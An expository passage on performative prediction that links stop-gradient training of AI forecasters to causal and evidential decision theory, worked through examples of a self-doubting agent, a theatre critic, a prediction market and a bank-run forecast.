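This equilibrium is a credence that Dave can actually have, whereas Paul's was a state of indecision between two acts that had become equally good. Dave never gets stuck in such a state. Suppose he has narrowed his options to 0.3 and 0.7 and thinks them equally likely. Then q is 0.5, and both options have a causal value of −0.29. If they were the only two, he would be in equilibrium. But a credence of 0.5 is also available and has a causal value of −0.25, which is better than the status quo, so he has to raise his probability of adopting it.

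The argument depends on Dave's freedom to have any credence. If he could only have credences in multiples of 0.2, 1/2 would be unavailable, and his deliberation would end evenly split between 0.4 and 0.6. Each has a causal value of −0.26 when q is 0.5. But whichever one he settles on, the probability that he is arrogant is then on the other side of 1/2, so he should expect a score of −0.28. Plommer objected to this discrepancy in Paul's mixture. If the only credences open to Dave were 0 and 1, his problem would have the same form as Death in Damascus. Under a strictly proper score, exactly one credence is the best reply to any given q, and the mixture disappears if that credence is available.

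### Training on the same curve

Suppose a program forecasts events that have probability f(p) = 1 − p whenever it forecasts p. Stop-gradient training works the same way whether the forecast causes this probability or is only a sign of it, because the stop-gradient treats f(p) as a constant in both cases. Under the quadratic score, the slope is 2(f(p) − p) = 2(1 − 2p), and each training step adds this slope, multiplied by a step size, to the forecast.

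With a step size of 0.1 and a first forecast of 0.3, the slope is 0.8, so the forecast moves to 0.38. This correction and each later one remove two fifths of the remaining distance to 1/2. The outcome depends heavily on the step size, as these runs from 0.3 show.

| Step size | Next four forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38, 0.428, 0.457, 0.474 |
| 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.62, 0.428, 0.543, 0.474 |
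| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.78, 0.108, 1, 0 |

In the last row, the third correction would carry the forecast past 1, so training caps it at 1, after which it alternates between 0 and 1. A correction with step size α multiplies the forecast's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 4α, and a negative factor means the forecast crosses to the other side. At α = 0.5 the factor is −1, so the distance never shrinks.

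With a step size of 0.5, the program moves the forecast all the way to f(p), exactly as Dave did when he adopted whatever credence looked best at the moment. Oesterheld and colleagues note that repeatedly replacing the forecast with f(p) always converges if f shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by at least some fixed proportion. Dave's curve leaves all distances unchanged, so it narrowly fails this condition.

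These figures assume that training uses the probability f(p) itself. If the program is given only the outcome, its corrections are the same on average. With a step size of 0.1, the forecast moves from 0.3 to 0.44 if the event happens and to 0.24 if it does not. Since the event has probability 0.7, the average is 0.38, as before, but a single run keeps fluctuating around 1/2 unless the steps get smaller over time. With a step size of 0.5, the forecast moves all the way to the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The event cannot happen after a forecast of 1 and is certain to happen after a forecast of 0, so every forecast from then on is wrong by the maximum amount.

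None of this changes where the correction is zero. For this curve and the quadratic score, that is at 1/2 and nowhere else. Oesterheld and colleagues give the slope for other scoring rules as

G″(p)(f(p) − p),

where G(p) is S(p, p), the expected score of an accurate forecast, and G″ is its second derivative. For the quadratic score G″ is 2 everywhere. A fixed point always makes the slope zero, but the converse requires G″ to be positive, and strict propriety doesn't quite guarantee that. The function G(p) = (p − 0.3)⁴, for example, yields a strictly proper rule whose G″ is zero at 0.3. A program trained with that rule on Dave's curve would receive no correction at 0.3, though the event would have probability 0.7 and a forecast of 0.7 would score better. The usual rules, including the logarithmic one, don't have this defect.

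### Five descriptions of the same forecasts

Dave's case has now brought together most of the ideas that connect stop-gradient training with causal decision theory. The connection holds for any response function f. Given certain assumptions, the following conditions on a forecast p are equivalent:

- p is a fixed point, so that f(p) = p;
- p is performatively stable, so that no p′ gives a higher value of S(p′, f(p)) than p does;
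- p and q = f(p) together form a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game called the oracle game;
- p is ratifiable, so that a forecaster who is sure of reporting p finds no p′ with a higher causal value;
- certainty of reporting p is a deliberational equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that fixed points, stable forecasts and Nash equilibria of the oracle game coincide. Treutlein and Hudson had already proved this for events that either happen or don't. Both works mention ratifiability and Greaves's deliberational theory only in a remark, without proof, but the arguments are short.

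Fixed points and stable forecasts coincide for any f, provided that the scoring rule is strictly proper and the forecaster is free to report any probability. (Dave lacked that freedom when he could think only in fifths.)

### The oracle game

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle game has two players, called the forecaster and the modeller here. The forecaster chooses p and receives S(p, q), so it tries to match the modeller's number, q. The modeller chooses q and receives S(q, f(p)), so it tries to match the probability that results from the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson suggest thinking of them as two parts of one oracle, one making the predictions and the other keeping the oracle's beliefs up to date.

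A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player would do better by changing their own choice alone. Suppose the forecaster's choice p and the modeller's choice q are such a pair. By strict propriety, the modeller's only best reply to p is f(p), so q = f(p). Since p is a best reply to q, it maximises S(·, f(p)), which is the definition of performative stability. Conversely, suppose p is stable and the modeller chooses q = f(p). The modeller cannot improve on an exact match, and the forecaster cannot improve on p because p is stable, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

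The modeller's payoff doesn't have to be the forecaster's scoring rule. Treutlein and Hudson base it on the squared error between q and f(p), but any other payoff that is highest only at q = f(p) would also work.

Dave's version of the game closely resembles matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If p and q could only be 0 or 1, the forecaster would want p = q and the modeller would want q = 1 − p, which is matching pennies. That game has no equilibrium in which each player simply picks a side. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes how James Joyce and Allan Gibbard used it to connect Nash equilibrium with causal decision theory. Suppose the players can predict each other accurately. If the player who wants to match shows heads, that is evidence that the opponent foresaw it and will show tails,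 so the player would rather have shown tails. Showing heads therefore fails Joyce and Gibbard's test of self-ratification, the causal form of ratifiability, but tossing the coin passes it.

Neither player in the oracle game needs to randomise. Even if the modeller chose q at random, S(p, q) is linear in q for any given p, so the forecaster's expected payoff would depend only on the average q, and the one best reply would be to report that average. The modeller has no reason to randomise against a definite p either. In Dave's game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 1/2, which is the probability of heads in matching pennies but here is a number the players choose directly.

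The players have to choose without seeing each other's choice. Perdomo and colleagues also studied a version in which one player moves first. If the forecaster commits to p and the modeller then replies with f(p), the forecaster can foresee the reply and will choose the score-maximising forecast. In the election example, the forecast is 0.75 when the players choose simultaneously and 0.833 when the forecaster moves first.

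### Ratifiable forecasts

When a forecast cannot affect the event, the causal condition for ratifiability, put into forecasting terms, is the definition of performative stability. Dave's credence cannot affect the event. For him 1/2 is ratifiable but 0.3 is not, because once he is sure his credence is 0.3, 0.7 looks better.

A poll does not meet it. To apply the causal condition to a pollster, we have to choose states of the world that the poll cannot change, and the poll can change who wins. A better candidate is the function f, which describes how the voters would react to each possible poll. The causal value of reporting p′ is then S(p′, f(p′)), whichever forecast the pollster was sure of making. Her only ratifiable forecast is therefore the score-maximising one, 0.833, and the self-consistent forecast of 0.75 is not ratifiable.

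Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this result by stipulating that the forecaster believes the connection through f(p) is acausal. That belief is correct in Dave's case, so causal decision theory would lead someone in his position to treat f(p) just as the stop-gradient does.

### Deliberational equilibria

Greaves's proof uses the formula 1 − x only to find the value of q at the end, so it extends to other response functions. If f(x) replaces 1 − x, q is the average of f(x) weighted by m. The unique best reply to q is still q, and the status quo is still worse than reporting q unless the forecaster is certain of reporting q. If she is certain, the average of f(x) is f(q), so q = f(q). Conversely, a forecaster who is certain of reporting a fixed point p gives the event probability f(p) = p, and no other forecast then has a higher causal value. The deliberational equilibria are therefore exactly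 the states in which the forecaster is certain of reporting a fixed point. The proof doesn't require f to be continuous, but like the argument about ratifiability, it requires that the forecast have no effect on the event.

A forecaster in training and a deliberator can take different routes to the same resting points. The forecaster has a single forecast p at each stage and uses f(p). The deliberator spreads her credence over many possible forecasts and uses the average of f. If f is a straight line, as it is for Dave, the average of f(x) equals f at the average x, so only her average forecast matters. If f is curved, these two values can differ until she becomes certain of one forecast.

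Dave and the program also differ in how much each has to know about itself. Konek and Levinstein assume that their agents can always tell what credences they have. Without this ability, settling on 0.3 would give Dave no reason to leave it. But a person may be willing to bet at odds that fit a credence of 0.3 and still be wrong about what his credence is. If Dave has a credence of 0.3 but is convinced that it is 0.7, he will think the probability that he is arrogant is 0.3 and see nothing to correct. A program doesn't have this problem in training, because the outcomes depend on the forecast it actually made and the corrections follow the outcomes.

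### Choosing a credence or having one

Greaves's framework treats ending up with a credence as something a person can choose, as one chooses a city. Konek and Levinstein think this confuses two kinds of assessment, which they illustrate with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Acts are like the man's purchases, and are good to the extent that they make the world fit our desires. Credences are like the detective's record, so on Konek and Levinstein's view one should judge them by how well they fit the world, not by what adopting them would cause.

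The distinction makes no practical difference for Dave. Adopting a credence doesn't change his character, so the act of adopting credence y and the state of having it both get the value S(y, q). The distinction matters for Alice, because her confidence affects her boss. Suppose her credence is 0.3 and her chance of promotion is therefore 0.7. A credence of 0.7 would best fit the world as it now is. But adopting it would lower her chance to 0.3, so if she cares only about accuracy, she does best to adopt a credence of 0.5. Stop-gradient training follows the assessment by fit. It corrects a forecast of 0.3 toward 0.7, and only the step size determines whether the forecast overshoots.

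An evidential theorist would also tell Dave to have a credence of 1/2. She values each credence x by S(x, 1 − x), which for the quadratic score is −(1 − 3x + 3x²) and has its highest value, −0.25, at 1/2. The term that a stop-gradient deletes is f′(p)(2p − 1), and on Dave's curve f′(p) is −1. Restoring this term changes the slope from 2(1 − 2p) to 3(1 − 2p), so a program that got credit for moving the outcome would move toward the same forecast 1.5 times as fast. The two methods happen to agree because Dave's curve crosses the diagonal at 1/2, where the event is as uncertain as it can be and a slight change in its probability doesn't affect the score. If a sloping curve crosses anywhere else between 0 and 1, the deleted term is not zero at the crossing, and the self-consistent forecast no longer has the highest score.

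## A forecast with partial influence: where causal and evidential reasoners give different answers

Now take a curve that crosses the diagonal at 0.3 instead of 1/2. A theatre critic forecasts the probability p that a new play will still be running in a year, and once she has made her forecast, the play's chance is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25(p − 0.3).

If she moves her forecast ten percentage points away from 0.3, the chance moves two and a half points in the same direction. Her editor pays her according to the quadratic score, and she cares only about the payment.

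### Why 0.2 scores better than 0.3

A self-consistent forecast has to satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.25(p − 0.3). Subtracting 0.3 from both sides leaves p − 0.3 = 0.25(p − 0.3), which is true only at 0.3. To find the score-maximising forecast, we put this f into the slope of S(p, f(p)):

2(f(p) − p) + 0.25(2p − 1) = (0.45 − 1.5p) + (0.5p − 0.25) = 0.2 − p.

The slope is positive below 0.2 and negative above it, so 0.2 has the highest expected score. The play's chance is then 0.275.

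The expected score is −0.205 for a forecast of 0.2 and −0.21 for a forecast of 0.3. At 0.3 the critic makes no error, and the whole loss comes from uncertainty about the play, which contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. At 0.2 her error adds 0.075², or about 0.0056, to the loss. But the play is more likely to close, so its outcome is easier to predict, and the uncertainty contributes only 0.275 × 0.725, or about 0.1994.

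Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out the best forecast for every curve of this kind. If the fixed point is c and the slope a is less than one half, it is

c − a(1 − 2c)/(2 − 4a),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. The critic therefore understates the chance of a play that will probably close and overstates the chance of one that will probably run. She is accurate only if c is 1/2 or already 0 or 1. Chan proves that other strictly proper rules fail in the same way, provided that they treat the two outcomes symmetrically.

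### One curve, two stories

The curve gives the play's chance for each forecast but does not show why the two are related. One possible explanation is that the critic publishes her forecast. A high forecast leads readers to buy tickets and a low one keeps them away, so the forecast changes the play's chance.

In the other story, the critic seals her forecast in an envelope, and nobody reads it until the year is over. But last month the producer hired a consultant who knows her habits well enough to predict her number accurately. The higher the predicted number, the more advertising the producer bought. A sealed forecast of 0.2 therefore indicates that there has been little advertising, and the play's chance given that forecast is again 0.275. A common cause could produce the same curve without a consultant. For example, gossip about the leading actor might lower the critic's opinion of the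 play and also keep audiences away.

An evidential reasoner asks, for each number p she could report, how likely the play is to last given that she reports p. That probability is f(p) in both stories, so she maximises S(p, f(p)) and reports 0.2 in both.

If a causal reasoner publishes her forecast, she counts its full effect on readers and reports 0.2. If she seals it, it can't affect the advertising, which is already in place. Suppose she is sure that she will write 0.2. She then puts the play's chance at 0.275, and with that chance held fixed, she expects a score of −0.199 from writing 0.275 and −0.205 from writing 0.2. So 0.2 is not ratifiable. Once she is sure she will write 0.275, the chance becomes 0.294, and once she is sure of 0.294, it becomes 0.298. The only forecast she can ratify is 0.3. Like the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, she can expect to do worse than her evidential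 colleague, though here only slightly.

Stop-gradient training applies the correction 2(f(p) − p) in both stories, and this is zero only at 0.3.

| | Published forecast | Sealed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoner | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Causal reasoner | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Stop-gradient forecaster | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Whether the forecast is sealed or published, the stop-gradient forecaster acts like a causal reasoner who believes that her number is evidence about the outcome but has no effect on it. A stop-gradient therefore doesn't turn a forecaster into a causal reasoner: in the table, the two agree about the sealed forecast but not about the published one.

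This comparison covers only outputs, so the forecaster need not contain any such belief and may even model its influence correctly. Treutlein and Hudson describe how this could happen in a program trained on historical data. The program learns a good model of the world and learns to match its forecasts to that model. It never learns to exploit its influence, because its forecasts can't change past data. When it later makes a forecast that can affect the outcome, it may predict that effect and still not exploit it.

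### Alice and her boss

Greaves's Promotion case confirms that causal reasoners can take influence into account. Alice's credence x that she will be promoted causes her chance of promotion to be 1 − x, but she cannot affect her boss's disposition to favour the unconfident. If she knows that disposition, a causal theorist values each credence by S(x, 1 − x). An evidential theorist uses the same expression, because 1 − x is also the chance of promotion given that Alice has credence x. Greaves's causal and evidential theories therefore both recommend 1/2.

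Stop-gradient training can also settle on 1/2, so the original case does not distinguish it from the two theories. If the boss had milder prejudices and Alice's chance were 0.3 + 0.25(x − 0.3), both theories would recommend a credence of 0.2, while a stop-gradient forecaster would settle on 0.3.

### The same distinction in causal diagrams

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents decision problems as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The evidential reasoner conditions on her decision D, calculating the expected value of each option d given D = d. The causal reasoner calculates it under an intervention, written do(D = d), which sets the decision from outside. The intervention therefore cuts every arrow into the decision and leaves the arrows out of it.

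Two causal diagrams can represent Newcomb's problem. In one, a predisposition of the agent affects both the choice and the prediction. In the other, the agent's decision rule affects both the choice and how the predictor arrives at a prediction. In both diagrams, conditioning on the choice changes the probability of the million, because the choice is evidence about the predisposition or the rule, but intervening on the choice does not change that probability.

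The published forecast has a causal arrow from the critic's number to ticket sales, and intervening on the number leaves that arrow intact. The sealed number is connected to the advertising only through the habits that the consultant studied, and intervening on the number cuts the arrow from those habits to it. Forcing the critic to write 0.2 would therefore not change the play's chance, which the advertising had already set.

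A stop-gradient cuts a different arrow, the one from the forecast to the event. The sealed forecast has no such arrow because it cannot affect the event.

The diagrams also show what each reasoner needs to know. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an evidential reasoner can estimate the relevant probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem. A causal reasoner needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the decisions and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. Records of the critic's forecasts and how the plays fared would look the same in both stories. An editor could tell the stories apart by picking the numbers at random, because the plays' chances would still follow the numbers if they were published but not if they were sealed.

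Levinstein and Soares proposed functional decision theory for cases like Death's appointment. MacDermott and colleagues represent its followers as intervening further back, on the decision rule. If the consultant's prediction depends on the critic's rule, a functional reasoner would write 0.2 in her sealed forecast, as the evidential reasoner does. If gossip about the actor produced the correlation, changing her rule would not change the gossip, so she would take the play's prospects as given, as the causal reasoner does.

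### If nobody had made a forecast

A forecaster could also disregard its own forecast, both as a cause and as evidence, and report the chance the event would have had if nobody had forecast it. Chan treats this as the honest answer. In Chan's model of the critic's curve, that chance is 0.3, the same as the fixed point, so this forecaster and the stop-gradient forecaster give the same answer for different reasons.

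Another of Chan's curves separates them. It describes events for which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. If the event would have a chance of 0.3 without a forecast, the curve is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.8(p − 0.5)².

The chance is 0.3 if no forecast is made, but reporting 0.3 raises it to 0.332. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.325, which is more useful to a reader who wants to know what to expect after reading the forecast.

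Treutlein and Hudson nevertheless think it is safest for an AI system to predict only things it cannot influence. A system with a stop-gradient does not choose between self-consistent forecasts by their scores, but its search for one may still affect the world. A forecaster can avoid the influence, without describing a world that never existed, by making a separate forecast for each value of the variable that carries the influence. For example, the critic could state the play's chance for each possible level of ticket sales in the first month. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that these conditional probabilities do not depend on the forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated variable and no hidden factor affects both that variable and the outcome.

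### An evidential reasoner who knows her own draft

We assumed in the table that the evidential reasoner learns something from her final report. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1980s that a person who already knows her own beliefs and desires may learn nothing more from her choice. Their argument is known as the tickle defence of evidential decision theory.

Suppose you face Newcomb's problem and feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have checked your finger, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so you will take both boxes even if you are an evidential theorist. Real predictors don't provide a tickle, but Eells thought that any common cause of a rational person's act and the state of the world must work through that person's beliefs and desires. Knowledge of those attitudes, which he called a metatickle, would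 then have the same effect as the tickle.

The critic's version of a metatickle is a draft forecast. Suppose she notices an inclination to write 0.2 in her sealed forecast. If the consultant foresaw that inclination, the play's chance is 0.275. As long as the number she finally writes gives no evidence about the consultant's prediction beyond what the draft gives, she can hold the chance fixed at 0.275 and do best by writing 0.275. But 0.275 is then her new draft, and it is better evidence of what the consultant predicted, so she now puts the chance at 0.294. She can stop revising only when her draft is 0.3.

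Knowing her draft doesn't change what an evidential critic publishes, because readers respond to the number in the newspaper, and a lower published number still means a lower chance. An evidential critic who knows her draft therefore publishes 0.2 and seals 0.3, just as the causal reasoner does. So we can't conclude from a sealed forecast of 0.3 that its author reasons causally. A published forecast of 0.3 fits neither theory, unless its author is mistaken about the readers.

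Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may stop earlier than Eells and Jeffrey supposed. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box looks better to an evidential reasoner whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. In Skyrms's model, the act stops being evidence about what is in the box only as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. An undecided agent starts to lean towards taking one box. As she gets more certain, the difference in probability shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the two options look equally good and deliberation stops. She is then nearly sure that she will take one box, but her act is still slight evidence about what is in it.

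Huttegger replies that a rational agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two options look equally good. As long as her act is still evidence about the box, she may have more to learn about her own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, this learning follows its own rule and steadily reduces the difference in probability. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but she eventually starts to lean towards taking both, and her deliberation can settle only when she is certain that she will take both.

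Screening does not have to be complete for this to happen. In Newcomb's problem, it is enough to bring the difference below 0.001. The critic has no such threshold. Suppose that even when she knows her draft, each point by which her final number departs from it still shifts her estimate of the chance by k points. The slope of her expected score at a settled forecast is then 2(f(p) − p) + k(2p − 1), and it is zero at

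p = (0.45 − k)/(1.5 − 2k).

If she learns nothing from her draft, k is 0.25 and she writes 0.2. She writes 0.269 at k = 0.1, 0.297 at k = 0.01, and 0.3 only at k = 0. Any information left in the final number moves it away from the self-consistent forecast, but only slightly if little is left.

Huttegger accepts that the defence sometimes fails. It works for an agent who acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. It can fail if hidden factors also influence her, or if she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. For example, the critic may always trim her number at the last minute without realising it. A consultant who has noticed this habit knows something about her choice that she can't learn from her drafts. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet this kind of predictor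 more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect a program.

The philosopher David Lewis agreed that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem if rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that any theory is hard to follow for someone who lacks the inputs its calculations need. That answer is fair if the question is which theory is correct, but it is less helpful for predicting what a particular forecaster will report, because that depends on how much the forecaster knows about itself.

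### How far apart the two answers can be

For the critic, the two answers differ by ten percentage points, and the score-maximising forecast is wrong by seven and a half. The condition for that forecast explains the size of the error. Under the quadratic score, if the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero. Rearranging the slope formula then gives

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| × |p − 1/2|.

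The critic's error is therefore 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any number of outcomes. Let L be the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two forecasts. The error is at most L times the forecast's distance from the uniform forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. If L is less than 1, f has only one fixed point, and the forecast's distance from it is at most L/(1 − L) times its distance from the uniform forecast. The critic's case meets both bounds exactly, since one third of 0.3 is 0.1.

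A stronger connection does not always mean a larger error. These are the results for curves with a fixed point at 0.3 but different slopes.

| Slope | Score-maximising forecast | Resulting chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.2975 | 0.0225 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When the slope is 0.375 or more, the critic does best to forecast that the play will certainly close. Her forecast can't go below zero, and as the slope increases, the play's chance of staying open falls towards zero too. At a slope of 0.9 her forecast is nearly right, although the play would have had a 0.3 chance of staying open if she had forecast 0.3.

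### Changing the reward

Other scoring rules give different errors. Under the logarithmic score, the critic's best forecast is about 0.23, after which the play's chance is about 0.28. With G(p) as the expected score of an accurate forecast, the slope of S(p, f(p)) is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

So an error remains unless f′ or G′ is zero at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, when the response function varies at random in a sufficiently smooth way, a score-maximising forecast between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being a fixed point.

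For a yes-or-no event, we can make the error as small as we like by choosing a rule in which G′ is always small compared with G″, such as one with an exponential G. With G(p) = e^(25p), the critic reports about 0.313 and the play's chance is about 0.303, so she is off by about one percentage point.

The drawback of this rule is that it rewards accuracy very unevenly. It penalizes a small misreport about 65 times as heavily when the event's probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An editor would have to pay enormous sums for accuracy about some plays and almost nothing for accuracy about others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error very small has this defect, and point out that an AI model trained with such a rule might forecast much worse where the rule gives little incentive for accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error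 arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength.

Chan considers fines as an alternative. The editor sometimes audits the critic, and the expected fine grows with the square of the distance between her forecast and 0.3. If the expected fine is half that squared distance, her best forecast is 0.25. Larger fines bring her closer to 0.3, but she never quite reaches it under the quadratic score. If the editor kept the fines but paid her a flat fee instead of the score, her best forecast would be 0.3. But the auditor must be able to find out that 0.3 was the right number, and Chan says it is unclear how anyone could impose such a fine on an algorithm; a stop-gradient removes the incentive without one.

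### Random response functions

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts over five outcomes. For each, they computed the self-consistent forecast and the forecast with the highest quadratic score. They abandoned 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948.

The score-maximising forecast was, on average, at a distance of 0.100 from the probabilities it brought about and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. These distances combine the differences for all five outcomes. For example, a forecast that is seven percentage points too high for one outcome and seven too low for another is at a distance of about 0.1.

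The inaccuracy varied widely across runs, with a median of 0.076 and an upper quartile of 0.138. It correlated more closely with the self-consistent forecast's distance from the uniform one (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). The general bound was also much looser than it is for the critic. It exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average when calculated from the strength of the influence alone, and by 0.064 when the forecast was also known.

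These figures describe randomly generated worlds, whose distribution is not based on the influence of actual polls or economic forecasts. They do show that the critic's error of 0.075 did not result from an unusual curve.

### Traders with little influence

When there are many forecasters, each may have so little influence that exploiting it would gain them almost nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which each trader submits a forecast and receives a score. The public sees only the average of these forecasts, weighted by each trader's share w of the market's capital. The event then occurs with probability f(average).

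If a trader changes their forecast by one point, the average moves by w points. The trader's incentive to distort is therefore w times what it would be for a lone forecaster. In an equilibrium, where no trader can gain by changing only their own forecast, the bound on each trader's error shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose that the market replaces the critic and that all its traders have the same weight. The equilibrium forecast is then

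p = (0.45 − 0.25w)/(1.5 − 0.5w).

| Number of traders | Market forecast | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.2931 | 0.2983 |
| 100 | 0.2993 | 0.2998 |

This is the formula for the critic who knew her draft, with k equal to 0.25w. A trader with one hundredth of the market has almost no influence and forecasts almost as if they had none. The traders as a group still influence the play's chance as much as the critic did, but no single trader can gain much from it. Each trader maximises their own score with true beliefs about their own influence, and their combined forecast is close to the one a stop-gradient would produce.

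The result depends on every trader being small. If one trader holds half the capital and many tiny traders hold the rest, the large trader reports about 0.266 and the small ones about 0.295. The market's published forecast is about 0.280, but the play's chance is 0.295, so only the small traders' forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that one might then prefer to consult the small traders directly, but if everyone did, the outcome would no longer depend on the market's average in the way the model assumes.

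## A bank run with three self-consistent forecasts: which are stable and which is chosen

The critic's curve crosses the diagonal only once, so only one forecast of the play's chance could be accurate. Some events allow several. The founder's startup had a true chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of these numbers the AI system announced, and Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example with an exact formula. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability p of a run on a certain bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. They read the forecast before they decide what to do, and the probability of a run becomes

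f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product of the three brackets is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the self-consistent forecasts. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the product is positive, and a run is less likely than the forecast. A forecast of 0.5 produces a 0.476 chance of a run. Between 0.6 and 0.9 a run is more likely than the forecast, and a forecast of 0.7 produces a chance of 0.718. A forecast of 0 produces a chance of 0.081, and a forecast of 1 produces a chance of 0.946.

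### Which forecasts attract

All three self-consistent forecasts are performatively stable, because fixed points always are under a strictly proper scoring rule. They are also ratifiable for a forecaster who believes its forecast is evidence about the depositors but does not influence them.

The three self-consistent forecasts differ in what happens after a small mistake. If the newspaper prints 0.61, the chance of a run is 0.6122, so the correction moves the forecast up, away from 0.6. If it prints 0.59, the chance is 0.5877, so the correction moves the forecast down, also away from 0.6. The table follows a newspaper that fully retrains its system in every round, so each new forecast equals the chance of a run that the previous forecast produced.

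| Rounds of retraining | Start just below 0.6 | Start just above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.519 | 0.670 |
| 15 | 0.367 | 0.759 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.858 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.894 |

Two newspapers that began two percentage points apart end up forecasting 0.1 and 0.9, and both are right. Under this procedure, every starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every one above it leads to 0.9. A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the basin of 0.6 contains only 0.6 itself.

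The slope of f explains the difference. It is

f′(p) = −4.5p² + 4.8p − 0.035,

which comes to 0.4 at p = 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. If a forecast is a small distance d from a fixed point p\*, the resulting probability is about f′(p\*) × d from p\*. Full retraining therefore multiplies a small distance by the slope. Near 0.1 each round leaves about two fifths of the distance, and near 0.6 each round adds more than a fifth to it. The forecast returns to the fixed point if the slope lies strictly between −1 and 1.

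Gradient training moves the forecast only part of the way. Under the quadratic score, a step of size α adds 2α(f(p) − p) to the forecast, which multiplies a small distance from p\* by

1 − 2α(1 − f′(p\*)).

If the slope is below 1, this factor lies between −1 and 1 as long as α is smaller than 1/(1 − f′(p\*)), so small enough steps bring the forecast back. If the slope is above 1, the factor is greater than 1 however small the steps are. At p\* = 0.6, it is 1 + 0.45α.

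| Slope at the fixed point | Full retraining | Small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | moves away | returns |
| Between −1 and 1 | returns | returns |
| Above 1 | moves away | moves away |

Dave's curve has a slope of exactly −1, so he alternated between 0.3 and 0.7 when he changed his mind completely each time but approached 1/2 when he moved in small steps. For a single event, other scoring rules change the size of each step but not the condition for stability, provided that G″ is positive at the fixed point. For forecasts over several outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that small steps return to a fixed point if the influence there is weak enough. How weak depends on the scoring rule, because some rules correct errors more strongly in some directions than in others. The quadratic rule corrects errors equally in all directions, and under it the influence is weak enough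 if it shrinks small distances.

We should expect a curve like this to have a repelling fixed point between two attracting ones. The curve starts above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends below it at p = 1. If it is smooth and never merely touches the diagonal, its three crossings must go downwards, then upwards, then downwards again. Its slope is below 1 at every downward crossing and above 1 at every upward one. So when such a curve has several self-consistent forecasts, small gradient steps can reach only those at the downward crossings.

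### Attraction depends on the procedure

Whether a forecast is ratifiable depends only on f and the scoring rule, but whether it attracts nearby forecasts also depends on how the forecaster revises them. A different procedure could find 0.6 easily. A forecaster that knew f could solve f(p) = p by Newton's method, which draws a tangent to the curve and moves to where the tangent meets the diagonal. Starting from 0.55, the method reaches 0.598 in one step and is within a thousandth of 0.6 after two. If the newspaper printed 0.6, the forecast would be accurate and ratifiable.

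Arntzenius points out that if a rational person really deliberated step by step, the equilibrium she reached could also depend on her initial credences and on the exact rule she used to revise them. Drawing on Skyrms's work, he says the same about games, where the players' initial credences and updating rules determine which Nash equilibrium they reach.

Suppose a deliberator has narrowed her options to forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and her forecast is only evidence about the run. If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either, she puts the chance of a run at 0.5. If she thinks she is three times as likely to choose 0.9 as 0.1, she puts it at 0.7. Suppose she then adopts whichever forecast looks best and repeats the process. She moves to 0.5 and from there to 0.1 in the first case, and to 0.7 and from there to 0.9 in the second. She started with the same two accurate forecasts in both cases,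 and only her guess about which she would choose was different.

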